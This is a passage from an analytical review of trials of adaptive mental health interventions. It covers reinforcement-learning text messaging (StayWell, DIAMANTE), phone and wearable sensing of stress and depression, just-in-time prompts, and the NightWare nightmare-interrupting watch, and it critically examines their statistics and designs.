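The interns' messages went out at random, so that trial could only suggest a rule for sending them. A research group at the University of California let reinforcement learning choose people's daily texts in two trials, StayWell, which tried to raise mood, and DIAMANTE, which tried to get people walking. Each trial had a comparison group that received texts from the same pool at random, to isolate the benefit of targeting, and a control group that received only questions about mood. The learning program did better than random texts on walking, but not clearly better on depression or anxiety. Details of both trials make it doubtful that these results mean such programs can steer behaviour but not mood.

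### StayWell

*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports on StayWell, a 60-day texting intervention with 1,121 American adults, most of whom joined through social media advertisements. Participants' PHQ-8 depression scores averaged 11 at the start, just inside the moderate range.

Every day, all three groups were asked, "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?" The control group got no advice, while the other two groups could get a tip three hours before the question, such as "What are three things that you are thankful for?" The tips fell into six categories based on CBT and dialectical behaviour therapy, a related treatment that teaches people to tolerate distress. Counting "no tip", the software had seven options and three time windows between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., which made 21 combinations to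 choose from each day.

In the adaptive group, the reward was the mood rating. Each person had their own linear regression, an equation that predicts the next rating by adding up weighted facts. In outline:

predicted mood = usual level + effect of last week's mood + effect of the day of the week + effect of recent tips + effect of today's tip + effect of today's time window

Every morning the program re-estimated the weights from that person's data alone and looked for the tip and time with the highest predicted rating. In principle it could learn that one user feels better after advice about exercise and another without any advice.

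About 85 percent of participants completed the final questionnaires.

| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with final scores | 313 | 322 | 314 |
| PHQ-8, start to end | 11.52 to 8.38 | 10.89 to 8.39 | 10.91 to 8.25 |
| Fall in PHQ-8 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| GAD-7, start to end | 10.56 to 7.62 | 9.81 to 7.71 | 9.95 to 7.77 |
| Fall in GAD-7 | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

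The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant for depression (p = 0.234) and narrowly missed significance for anxiety (p = 0.053). Dividing each difference by the SD of the changes gives these effect sizes, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive against control | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.32) |
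| Adaptive against random | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.18 (0.02 to 0.33) |
| Random against control | −0.03 (−0.19 to 0.12) | −0.02 (−0.17 to 0.14) |

Two of the intervals for anxiety exclude zero, but they are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, the upper limits against the control group rule out a benefit of more than about 1.3 points on the PHQ-8 and 1.5 on the GAD-7. They are consistent with an effect as large as the 0.15 in the pooled app trials, but they exclude the effect of 0.5 that the research group had once planned for between learned and random texts. That figure comes from the protocol for an earlier version of the program, *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19* (Figueroa, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021).

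The adaptive group's slightly larger improvement may not come from the algorithm. That group started about 0.6 points worse on both questionnaires and finished roughly level with the others, which regression to the mean could partly explain. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.64 between first and last scores. A rough correction based on that correlation shrinks the effects against the control group to about 0.04 for depression and 0.10 for anxiety, and both intervals then include zero.

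The worse start may come from how people were enrolled. The researchers removed 97 people in the adaptive group from the analysis because a coding error kept them from getting the texts the algorithm was supposed to choose. The trial allocated people in equal numbers, so this should have left the adaptive group about 97 people smaller than the others. Instead it was the largest, with 378 people against 377 and 366. All 378 have a recorded answer about past use of mental health services, compared with 142 people in the random group and 196 in the control group. Perhaps the researchers enrolled replacements for the adaptive group later, which would mean the comparison is not fully randomised, but the paper does not explain this.

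This was the group's second coding error. An error in the earlier version, StayWell at Home, gave everybody random texts, according to *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety*, so that trial never tested the algorithm.

### How much the StayWell algorithm adapted

Even when the software worked as intended, the adaptive group seems to have received nearly random tips. In both groups, each person got each category about eight times on average. If the algorithm had found somebody's best category, it should have sent that category far more often, perhaps 30 times in 60 days. But nobody in the adaptive group got any category more than 18 times, and the maximum in the random group was also 18. Chance would produce about the same maximum among that many people.

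Arévalo Avalos and colleagues write that the choice of categories varied more in the adaptive group, but their published counts don't show this. The algorithm may still have matched categories to particular days or learned something about timing, but the paper gives no figures for this. If it did neither, the two groups received practically the same treatment, and any difference between them is due to chance or recruitment.

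That also weakens the trial's most encouraging result. Among the 403 people who started with a PHQ-8 score below 10, scores fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive group than in the random group (interval 0.10 to 2.26). This was one of four tests the researchers ran after seeing the main results. With four independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 19 percent. People in this subgroup also improved by only 0.47 points on average across all three groups. Unless the control group got worse, the random group can hardly have improved, and much of the gap reflects that group's poor result.

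### DIAMANTE

In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. An app on each person's own phone counted their steps. The control group got one question a week about mood. The other two groups could also get two texts a day, one about yesterday's steps and one encouraging them to walk, such as a suggestion to visit a local park. Five options for the first text, four for the second and four time periods made 80 combinations. The reward was the number of steps over the coming day.

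The algorithm used Thompson sampling, a way of choosing between the text that has worked best so far and another that might work better. For each text, it kept a range of plausible success rates, which was wide when there was little data. Each morning it drew one value at random from every range, sent the text with the highest value, and later adjusted that text's range based on the result.

*Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes a simple version in which every result is a success or a failure and all success rates are equally plausible at the start. Suppose the program has sent a text about parks on four days and a text about health on ten, and the person walked more than usual on three of the parks days and five of the health days. The program's average estimates of the success rates are then 67 percent for parks and 50 percent for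 health. But the ranges of plausible success rates overlap, so the program still has a 23 percent chance of sending the health text the next morning. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the program sends the worse text less and less often.

DIAMANTE's version predicted how many steps a person would take from factors such as their recent walking, past messages, age and initial depression score. It also learned from all participants' data, as Aguilera and Lyles explain in their report to the project's funder, *Diabetes and Depression Text Messaging Intervention (DIAMANTE)*. StayWell's program, by contrast, started with no data for each new user.

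Unlike StayWell's algorithm, this one made choices that clearly differed from random ones. It sent texts about the benefits of walking on 37 percent of days and no encouraging text on 9 percent, compared with 25 and 24 percent in the random group.

| Group | Daily steps at start | After 24 weeks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 3,803 | 606 (19%) |
| Random | 3,698 | 3,757 | 59 (1.6%) |
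| Control | 3,480 | 3,616 | 136 (3.9%) |

The adaptive group gained an average of 547 more steps than the random group, as estimated from a fitted straight line. This is about 0.24 of the standard deviation between people, and the estimated probability of such a difference arising by chance is below one in a thousand.

This result deserves less trust than the p-value alone would justify. The adaptive group started lowest and ended only 46 steps ahead of the random group, so most of its gain was catching up. Based on the fitted lines, it walked the least of the three groups over the full 24 weeks.

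The analysis also allows for differences in how much people walk but assumes that everyone in a group has the same trend. A person's walking can increase or decrease over six months because of illness, a new job or the end of a lockdown. If these individual trends had a standard deviation of more than about 1,500 steps, which is plausible given how much the participants differed, the lead over the random group would no longer be statistically significant.

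The trial was also small. Aguilera and colleagues had planned for 276 participants but recruited 195 during the pandemic. The main analysis was "per protocol", meaning it left out people who did not take part as planned, mainly those without the app or with fewer than 28 days of step data. That can bias a comparison if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Among the 105 people recruited online, the three groups' trends did not differ significantly, so the overall result depends heavily on 63 patients from public clinics, about 21 per group.

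Finally, the adaptive group got about 18 percent more texts than the random group, because the algorithm rarely chose to send nothing. Some of the gain could therefore come from sending more texts, which doesn't require learning. More texts might also have led people to carry their phones more, and phones only count steps taken while people are carrying them. The adaptive group had 14 days of missing data per person, compared with 20 in the random group and 26 in the control group.

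Nobody seems to have published DIAMANTE's results for depression. In the protocol, *An mHealth app using machine learning to increase physical activity*, Aguilera, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) planned to compare PHQ-8 scores at six months. The 2024 paper gives only the starting average of 10.9. Leng (2025), in *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention on Improving Patient-Provider Health Care*, used answers from 156 people who completed both the starting and follow-up surveys, but only to study how patients rated communication with their doctors. DIAMANTE therefore provides no evidence that a program can improve mood by getting people to walk.

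### Possible reasons for the different results

StayWell's tips may have been too weak for any algorithm to improve mood much by choosing among them. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, tested this in StayWell's random group by comparing mood after each category of tip with mood when there was no tip. The best category raised mood by 0.053 points on the nine-point scale, or 0.03 SD, and none of the six effects was statistically significant. Even the upper end of the interval for the best category was about 0.16 points, or 0.08 SD. Sending everyone the best category every day would have raised mood by 0.03 points more than choosing categories at random.

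Some people may have responded more than others. Morning messages about building a sense of mastery or about relationships seemed to help people in poor or fair health. But Figueroa and colleagues tested at least 24 combinations of message category and circumstance, so one or two of the four significant differences they found could easily be false positives.

Weak messages explain StayWell's result well, but they make DIAMANTE's harder to explain. Its walking texts had no visible effect when sent at random, since the random group gained fewer steps than the control group. If better selection added 547 steps a day, some texts must have helped a great deal on the right day, and others must have done nothing or discouraged walking. Activity messages to the interns added 123 steps a day on average. A gain four times as large, from only better selection and a few extra texts, is surprising enough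 that chance deserves serious consideration.

The shortage of data is the other strong explanation for StayWell's result. With 74 percent of questions answered, the algorithm had about 44 ratings per person, or two for each of the 21 combinations of category and time. The earlier protocol used separate equations for category and time, which would leave only about six ratings per category. If half the variance in mood ratings is within a person, one person's ratings have an SD of about 1.3 points. The difference between two categories with six ratings each then has a standard error of 0.75 points, while the real average differences were below 0.06. Reliably detecting even a half-point difference would take about 106 ratings of each category, or two years of daily answers.

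An algorithm can act on uncertain estimates, though. Suppose people differ in what helps them, and the true effects of the seven options for any one person have an SD of 0.2 points. Always sending the option with the largest true effect could raise mood ratings by 0.27 points. Choosing an option based on six ratings of each would raise them by only about 0.10 points, or 0.05 SD of all mood ratings, and only at the end of the 60 days.

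Pooling everyone's data, as DIAMANTE did, removes much of the shortage of data. StayWell's adaptive group supplied nearly 17,000 ratings, enough to identify fairly small differences between categories. But a program that pools all its data mostly learns what works on average, and the tip that worked best on average had almost no effect. To do better, the program would have to find groups of people who respond alike, such as those in poor health, and combine their data with each person's own.

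The reward was a problem too. A step count arrives every day without a reply from the user, while a mood rating is missing whenever the user ignores the question, possibly on the worst days. The time of the question also affected the answer. In StayWell's random group, ratings were 0.086 points higher for the 3 to 6 p.m. time window than for the morning one, a bigger difference than any category of tip made. The question came three hours after the time chosen for the tip, so the algorithm could have raised its reward without improving anyone's mood by asking in the evening, when people felt slightly better anyway.

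Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that answering a daily mood question may itself improve mood, which would explain why the control group improved almost as much as the others. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* (Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. In two earlier StayWell at Home samples, of 303 and 266 people, mood ratings rose by about a third of a point over the first two or three weeks and then levelled off, whatever kind of tip people got. In the second sample, which included days without a tip, tips added a further 0.06 to 0.10 points, but none of these effects was significant.

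However, regression to the mean and ordinary recovery would produce the same early rise, and no version of StayWell included a group that was not asked the daily question. Participants in these samples answered only 60 percent of the questions, so the average could also have risen because unhappy people stopped replying. Any benefit from monitoring would have reached all three StayWell groups, so it cannot explain why the adaptive group did no better than the random one.

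The two results may not conflict. StayWell's estimates of the targeting gain were 0.13 and 0.18, and DIAMANTE's was 0.24, with a much wider margin of error than its published analysis implies. All three estimates are compatible with either a small real gain or no gain.

Better sensors would solve only part of the data problem. A watch that estimated mood all day would fill in missing ratings and average out some of the noise, but a program that sends one tip a day would still learn from only one tip a day. Sending tips more often could speed up learning, but people might stop paying attention.

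## Sensing stress and low mood from phones and wearables

Phones and watches record things that tend to change with mood, such as sleep, movement, time at home and heart rate, and software has to infer mood from them. A program that uses this estimate to decide when to help can misread the person's state, or it can read the state correctly but send help when the person cannot or will not use it.

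### How well a program can estimate depression

Kathan, Harrer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalised depression forecasting using mobile sensor data and ecological momentary assessment*, recruited 65 people with symptoms of depression who were starting an eight-week online treatment. Their phones recorded location, calls, screen use and a rough estimate of sleep. Participants also rated their feelings three times a day and filled in an evening diary, which included the PHQ-2, two questions about depression with a combined score from 0 to 6. Only 16 participants provided enough data to analyse, partly because recording kept failing on their own phones.

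Kathan and colleagues used a neural network to predict a person's PHQ-2 score that evening and, as a separate task, the next day's score, from up to seven days of data. They compared a general model with versions adapted to each person.

| Prediction | Average error, in points | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, general model | 1.062 | 0.60 |
| Same day, best personalised model | 0.801 | 0.73 |
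| Next day, general model | 1.539 | 0.11 |
| Next day, best personalised model | 1.349 | 0.35 |

Personalising cut the error by 25 percent for same-day predictions and 12 percent for next-day ones, but both comparisons were with another neural network, and a simple guess is a tougher test. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.62. If they followed a bell curve, always guessing the group's average would give an error of about 1.29, slightly better than the best next-day forecast. If about half the variance was within each person, as for the mood ratings discussed earlier, guessing each person's own average would give an error of about 0.9, not much worse than the best same-day model.

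The next-day forecast still contains some information, since a correlation of 0.35 is well above zero. The network probably had too little data to predict scores accurately, because sixteen people over eight weeks supply at most about 900 days of data and a network of this kind has thousands of adjustable weights.

The correlation of 0.73 also partly reflects differences between people, so a program can score well just by identifying who is generally more depressed. To decide when to act, a closed-loop system has to detect when a person is having a worse day than usual. Kathan and colleagues also report a "local" correlation, apparently calculated within each participant, which averaged 0.47 across the personalised models. That accounts for about a fifth of a person's day-to-day variation.

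Even that figure does not measure the accuracy of passive sensing alone, because the network's inputs included the participants' own ratings and diary answers, which contributed most to the predictions. For the same-day task, it apparently predicted the answers to two diary questions partly from answers to other questions about depression in the same diary. Sleep and location were also among the ten most useful inputs, but Kathan and colleagues did not test a model that used sensors alone. They suggest that asking people may be the easier way to make such forecasts widely available.

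Low errors for individual users can also mislead. With one method, the error ranged from 1.519 points for one participant to exactly zero for another. The participant with zero error most likely gave the same score every evening, and a prediction that never changes can't help a program choose when to act. *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression* (Alsalloum, Dalibalta and Hadijat, 2025) cites errors "as low as" 6 percent from a study of 14 people, which could mislead for the same reason.

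### Why models do worse on new people

The best same-day model relied on a simple change to the data. The software converted each reading into a distance from that person's usual level:

standardised reading = (reading − person's average) / person's SD

Three thousand steps in a day may be low for a postal worker and ordinary for a programmer. A general model treats the two days as identical, but standardising each count against the person's own average gives a low reading for the postal worker and one near zero for the programmer. The best next-day model went beyond standardisation by retraining the last layers of its network separately for each patient, while keeping the part trained on everyone's data.

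Both methods need data from the person first. Kathan and colleagues divided each participant's days into three parts and tested the network on one part after training it on the others. Because everyone in the test was also in the training data, the results don't show how well the network would work for a patient outside the original 16. Kathan and colleagues cite a study in which models that predicted depression in 57 students did not generalise to a more representative sample of 5,262 people.

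Standardising would not solve this completely, because the same change, such as spending a weekend at home, may be a sign of low mood in one person and a welcome rest in another. Its meaning can also change for one person after a new job, a baby or a lockdown, and a new phone may record the same behaviour differently. A model trained last year can then be wrong about somebody it used to predict well.

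*Links between self-monitoring data collected through smartphones and smartwatches* cites a systematic review that found only nine studies with at least 12 weeks of sensor data from depressed patients. Six of them found that the data could predict depressive episodes to some extent. In one, sleep measured by a Fitbit was associated with worsening over the following two weeks. A warning two weeks ahead could help a doctor, but an app could not use it to decide what to do on a particular afternoon.

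### Stress, minute by minute

Stress might be an easier target than depression because it changes faster and has physical signs that a sensor can pick up. The most careful test of this idea is Sense2Stop, a micro-randomised trial for people giving up smoking. Its protocol, *Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), describes 75 smokers who wear a chest band that records heartbeat and breathing, and a motion sensor on each wrist, for four days before they quit and ten days afterwards.

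*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) outlines how the software turns the body's signals into an estimate of stress. It summarises each minute as a set of numbers, which define a point in a space with many dimensions. A boundary in that space separates stressed minutes from calm ones. The software then converts the point's distance from the boundary, d, into a likelihood between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped curve whose usual form is

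likelihood of stress = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bd))

Here a and b are constants estimated from data. If the likelihood is high enough, the program counts the minute as "probably stressed".

Even a good stress detector can produce mostly false alarms, because most minutes are calm. Suppose someone is stressed for 60 of 600 waking minutes, and the detector catches 80 percent of the stressed minutes but also flags 10 percent of the calm ones. It will flag 48 stressed minutes and 54 calm ones.

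Sense2Stop randomises prompts separately in stressed and calm minutes, so that some prompts arrive in each. Participants get about three prompts a day, each suggesting one of three stress-management apps. The main outcome is whether the sensors detect stress in the next two hours. Battalio and colleagues expect stress to make smokers need help more but also make them less able to take it in. They predict that the greater need will outweigh this, so prompts will work better in stressed minutes. However, a breathing exercise directly changes breathing and heart rhythm, so the sensors could detect less stress even if the person felt no better.

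Northwestern University's registration, *Sense2Stop*, lists the trial as completed, but no results on this main question seem to have appeared. So the best available design for testing sensor-triggered stress prompts has not yet shown whether they work.

### Sensor-triggered help at work

In *Developing just in time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to counter stress*, Schwerdtfeger described a simpler trigger: a drop in heart rate variability that movement does not explain. This variation in the time between heartbeats tends to fall under stress. The method worked well in simulations but was hard to use in real time, and Schwerdtfeger called its use in the field "premature".

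RELAX, an app for stressed employees, has since used a trigger based on heart rate variability. In *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management*, Kunas and colleagues (2026) gave 46 people the app and an arm-worn sensor for six weeks. The app offered an exercise if two measures of variability were both in the most stressed quarter of the person's own values for two five-minute periods in a row. It also offered one if the person rated their mood 3 or lower out of 7.

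Two self-reported measures of stress fell slightly, but the others did not change. One physical measure, the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in heart rhythm, rose from 1.52 to 1.80, which would normally suggest more stress. Kunas and colleagues caution that this ratio is unreliable in everyday recordings. But the trigger used it as one of its two measures, and if the ratio is too unreliable to show whether stress fell, it is also too unreliable to show when people need help. The trial had no untreated group, so the small improvements could have happened without the app.

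For the last three weeks, the app chose exercises for half the participants using their own ratings, and for the other half using everybody's ratings. The two groups did not differ in stress. This is a weak test of personalisation, because each person received only about ten interventions over the six weeks and the app had 179 exercises to choose from. One person's ratings could hardly have improved its choices much. The sensor also captured only 45 to 60 percent of the data it should have, so the app could not detect stress from heartbeats much of the time.

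Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction*, used office equipment instead, running a program for four weeks on the computers of 43 employees of a large technology company. The program averaged five signals into a stress score: emails received, meetings that day, heart rate, facial expression on the webcam (frowning minus smiling), and how much of the working day had passed. The last signal rises every afternoon however the person feels. The program also asked people five times a day how stressed they were. When the readings suggested more stress than in the person's first week, a chatbot offered an exercise of under five minutes.

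Of 1,585 prompts, 563 (36 percent) led to a finished exercise. In the 521 exercises with ratings before and after, stress fell by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It fell in only 150 of them (29 percent). One reason may be that people often had little stress to relieve, since the self-reports behind the prompts averaged only 1.73 and a rating of 1 cannot go lower.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the average effect of a prompt. If the exercises caused the whole fall and ignored prompts did nothing, each prompt lowered stress by an average of 0.36 × 0.29, or about 0.10 points, which is about 0.1 SD of the ratings before an exercise. The real effect is probably smaller, because these changes were not compared with changes at similar moments when people did no exercise.

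Matching exercises to the person and their situation may reduce stress slightly more than choosing them at random. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) compared exercises that a program matched in this way with randomly chosen ones. Stress fell by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale after the matched exercises and by 0.39 after the random ones. This 0.25-point difference is about 0.13 SD if changes in stress have an SD of about 1.9 points, as they did on a similar scale in a trial of prompts to seek social support.

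Researchers have reported better results from some larger programs that include sensors. Alsalloum and colleagues describe one that combined a sensor-equipped shirt with lifestyle advice and online CBT, and reduced depressive symptoms by 0.39 SD compared with a control group. In another trial, soldiers who had CBT and a smartwatch app that detected stress and suggested ways of coping improved more than soldiers who had CBT alone. But the soldiers with the app also attended more therapy sessions, and their therapists could see the data. In a third trial, a wearable sensor triggered prompts, but participants also got a CBT program and a weekly call, while the controls were on a waiting list. None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of sensor-triggered prompts.

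### Asking instead of sensing

If sensor error were the main problem, programs that ask people how they feel should do much better. In *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025) tested such a program with eight stressed Japanese adults, who rated their stress from 0 to 100 three times a day. After a baseline of 7 to 14 days, the app began recommending breathing exercises for scores of 40 to 59, mindfulness for 60 to 79 and muscle relaxation for 80 or more. One person answered too few questions for their data to be analysed.

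| Participant | Average stress at baseline | Average stress with exercises | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 33.0 | −18.8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40.3 | 30.8 | −9.5 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 34.8 | −1.1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 55.4 | +10.9 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 40.6 | 64.2 | +23.6 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 46.1 | 34.0 | −12.1 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 36.8 | −0.2 | 0.12 |

A deadline or a holiday during the four weeks could cause changes of this size, so we can't conclude that the app helped participant 1 or harmed participant 6. Oba and colleagues report that no individual result was statistically significant, but their test could not have produced a significant result for any one person. It compares the real start date with the other dates that could have been randomly selected. With only eight possible baseline lengths, the smallest p-value one person could get is one in eight, or 0.125. Three of the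 seven people got about that value.

Across all participants, average stress fell by only one point, though the drop was statistically significant (p = 0.005). It probably reflects brief relief, because the ratings in the exercise phase came right after an exercise, while baseline ratings came at ordinary moments. Stress fell by about six points from just before an exercise to just after it, but the level before exercises was no lower than at baseline.

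Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, compared different ways of using people's answers. Their 25 participants were seeking psychotherapy and answered questions six times a day. The prompts encouraged them to contact someone they knew for support. Each time a participant answered, the software picked one of four rules at random:

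- Send a prompt if negative feelings, stress, loneliness or rumination scored 5 or more out of 7.
- Send a prompt if one of those scores was unusually high for that person, meaning more than two SDs above their own average.
- Send a prompt if the person said that talking to someone would help right now.
- Send nothing.

A personal threshold like the second rule can miss the people who feel worst most of the time. For example, someone whose loneliness averages 5, with an SD of 1, would have to score above 7 to trigger a prompt, which is impossible on this scale.

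Participants rated the timing best under the third rule, which sent a prompt when they had said that talking would help. Under that rule, they reported seeking support because of the prompt 43 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 23 percent under the two distress rules. But the third rule sent only 46 prompts, while the fixed distress cutoff sent 221. If those percentages hold for all the prompts, the third rule led to about 20 attempts to get support and the fixed cutoff to about 51. The third rule's higher rate may have little to do with timing, since people who want to talk may be more likely to call a friend anyway.

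Prompts increased support-seeking by 0.24 SD compared with similar moments without a prompt. Their effects on the four kinds of distress were 0.06 to 0.14 SD, and none was significant. The margin of error is about 0.17 SD, so a modest benefit remains possible. Two of the 25 participants reported fairly strong negative effects from taking part.

Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses*, describe a larger trial of self-report triggers, which has enrolled 213 adults but had not begun analysis when the protocol was published. Participants answer questions about stress eight times a day, and two-thirds of them get short exercises when their answers show more stress than is typical for them. The control group answers the same questions and gets the same general lessons on stress. Because no group gets the exercises at random times,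 the trial cannot show how much of any benefit comes from giving them when stress is high.

### When people can respond

Asking people to report how they feel largely avoids the first failure, misreading their state. But participants in Elmer and colleagues' study usually did not seek support even when they had just reported distress. Some had no time, and others thought nobody was available. In Oba and colleagues' trial, seven of the eight participants said the app's questions and suggestions came at the wrong times.

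People may also not want help when they are stressed. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (2025), two researchers tried a wearable stress detector on themselves and logged 98 events, some of them pleasant, such as celebrating an achievement. The researchers felt they needed help on only half the days with at least one stressful event. Better sensors could help a program detect stress more accurately without making it much better at deciding when to interrupt.

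Receptivity is a person's ability and willingness to use help at a given moment. Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, split it into accepting a prompt and being able to act on it. Their app contacted 70 students every hour for two weeks, suggested a task such as stretching, and let them answer "yes", "no" or "yes, but not feasible right now". Students answered 76 percent of the notifications, though they answered less often in the morning. They were more willing to do the tasks while walking or eating. But they did not have to do anything after answering. In the workplace study, where a prompt counted as successful only if the person finished an exercise, the success rate was less than half as high.

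Sahu and colleagues used Thompson sampling, the method from DIAMANTE, to choose tasks that students would accept. With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, it scored above 0.5 in every situation. This does not show that the algorithm learned much, because the researchers had already removed the tasks that most students in an earlier survey considered impractical, and they had no comparison group with randomly chosen tasks.

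The workplace study shows how the two failures can be linked, because its program was more likely to offer help on days when people had less time for it. A day full of meetings raised an employee's stress score and made a prompt more likely, but each meeting in the same half hour cut the odds of finishing an exercise by 38 percent. For someone with a one-in-three chance of finishing, one meeting lowered that chance to about one in four.

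Employees may have been more willing to respond to prompts when they felt more stressed. Their stress averaged 2.14 just before they did an exercise, compared with 1.73 in the ratings the prompts were based on. This goes against the worry in the Sense2Stop protocol that stress might put people off, though few of these employees were very stressed, and none had joined the study to quit smoking.

Predicting receptivity is difficult even with a lot of data. Suh and colleagues' model used data that included personality, age, meetings, emails and computer activity. On average, the chance of success it predicted was only seven percentage points higher for prompts that led to a finished exercise than for prompts that did not. But Sahu and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted prompts timed to their situation up to 40 percent more often than randomly timed ones. In the workplace study,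 a 40 percent higher response rate would raise the upper limit on a prompt's effect from 0.10 to about 0.15 points.

A simpler option is to let people choose the time. When employees postponed a prompt, their odds of finishing the exercise later were 77 percent higher, enough to raise a one-in-three chance to nearly one in two. Some of that difference must arise because people with no interest in an exercise had little reason to reschedule it. Another option is an action that needs no response, such as a watch vibration that interrupts nightmares.

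## A watch that interrupts nightmares and an implant that treats depression

A vibration on the wrist or an electrical pulse in the brain can affect a person who has no time or wish to do anything in response. NightWare, a prescription program for a smartwatch, vibrates when it detects signs of a nightmare. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave one woman with severe depression a brain implant that sends pulses when it detects signs of severe symptoms. Her depression scores fell far more than app users' scores typically do, but nobody has yet shown how much of that drop came from timing the pulses to her symptoms and how much came from the stimulation itself.

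### How NightWare works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described how the device works in its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *NightWare Kit, Apple iPhone, Apple Watch, Apple iPhone Charging Cable, Apple Watch Charging Cable* (2020). During sleep, the watch records heart rate and movement, and software combines them into a "Stress Index". For the first several hours of sleep, the software only records data to establish what is normal for that person, and then it sets a personal threshold. When the index exceeds the threshold, the watch vibrates, which is meant to interrupt the nightmare without waking the sleeper.

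*Real-world reduction in nightmare frequency and distress among San Francisco first responders* (Robertson, Wargo and Fay, 2026) describes the mildest vibration as three pairs of quarter-second taps. If the index stays high, the watch moves to three sets of three taps and then to five sets. It returns to the mildest level once the index falls. The program keeps updating the threshold from the last 1,000 minutes of sleep, or about two nights.

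NightWare therefore adapts to how a sleeper's body usually behaves, but neither description suggests that it learns which vibrations work best for that person. It is also unclear how well the index detects nightmares, and the FDA notes that the index is not a clinically validated measure of stress.

### Results against a sham watch

In the NightWare trial, 70 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and frequent nightmares wore a watch for 30 days. Half of them wore a sham, the device equivalent of a placebo pill, which looked the same and monitored sleep but never vibrated. The FDA's figures cover the 63 people who finished. The effect sizes below use the standard deviation of the changes, as for StayWell.

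| Outcome | Improvement with active watch | Improvement with sham watch | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep quality (main outcome) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.30 (−0.19 to 0.80) |
| Sleep disturbance typical of PTSD | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.45 (−0.05 to 0.95) |
| Nightmares | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.36 (−0.14 to 0.85) |
| PTSD symptoms | 9.9 | 6.5 | 0.29 (−0.21 to 0.79) |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.27 (−0.23 to 0.76) |
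| Daytime sleepiness | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.00 (−0.50 to 0.50) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. *A randomized sham-controlled clinical trial of a novel wearable intervention* (Davenport and Werner, 2023) analysed 65 of the veterans and also found no significant difference on any measure. Sleep quality improved about two-thirds as much with a watch that did nothing as with the working one. Most of the estimates are larger than the 0.15 for adaptive apps, but the trial stopped early and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or larger.

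Six people dropped out of the active group, including one who said the watch disrupted their sleep, and one dropped out of the sham group. If all seven had finished with no change in their sleep, the difference in sleep quality between the groups would have been 0.5 points instead of 1.0. Veterans who felt the watch vibrate could also work out which group they were in, which might have made them expect to improve.

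Even if the watch had clearly outperformed this sham, the result would not have shown how much of the benefit came from targeting the vibrations at nightmares. Measuring that would require a comparison with a watch that vibrated just as often but at random times.

### Frequent users and the FDA's decision

After seeing these results, Davenport and Werner left out the people who seldom wore the watch. The remaining people had used it on at least half of nights, according to Robertson and colleagues. Among them, sleep quality improved significantly more with the active watch than with the sham.

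This comparison is no longer properly randomised, because the vibrations can influence who keeps wearing the watch, and the sham watch doesn't vibrate. Suppose the vibrations improve sleep by two points for half of users and worsen it by two points for the other half, who then stop wearing the watch. The average effect across all users is zero, but the remaining users do two points better than the sham group.

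Apple (2022) nevertheless promoted the result for frequent users, and quoted NightWare's chief executive as saying that the trial's results "demonstrate NightWare's efficacy". The results are compatible with a useful effect but don't demonstrate one.

The FDA had already authorised the device in November 2020, through a route for new kinds of device. The agency acknowledged that the differences were not significant and based its decision on a favourable trend, low risk and the lack of a similar device for people who want an alternative to medication. It concluded that "probable benefits outweigh the probable risks" and requires a warning that the device is not a stand-alone treatment. That standard is reasonable for a watch that people can take off, but the authorisation does not mean the FDA found proof that NightWare works.

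Later evidence has not settled the matter. Robertson and colleagues, whose study involved NightWare staff, followed ten police officers and firefighters for 60 days. Nights with nightmares fell from 5.2 to 3.6 a week, an effect size of 1.0. However, the study had no control group, and everyone had at least three nightmares a week on entry. The same within-group calculation gives the *sham* watch in the earlier trial an effect size of 0.76 for sleep quality and 0.61 for nightmares. The company has completed a second sham-controlled trial, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Remote study of NightWare for PTSD with nightmares*, but no results seem to have appeared. DecenTrialz lists a further trial by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with 125 participants planned.

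### Finding a signal and a site in one brain

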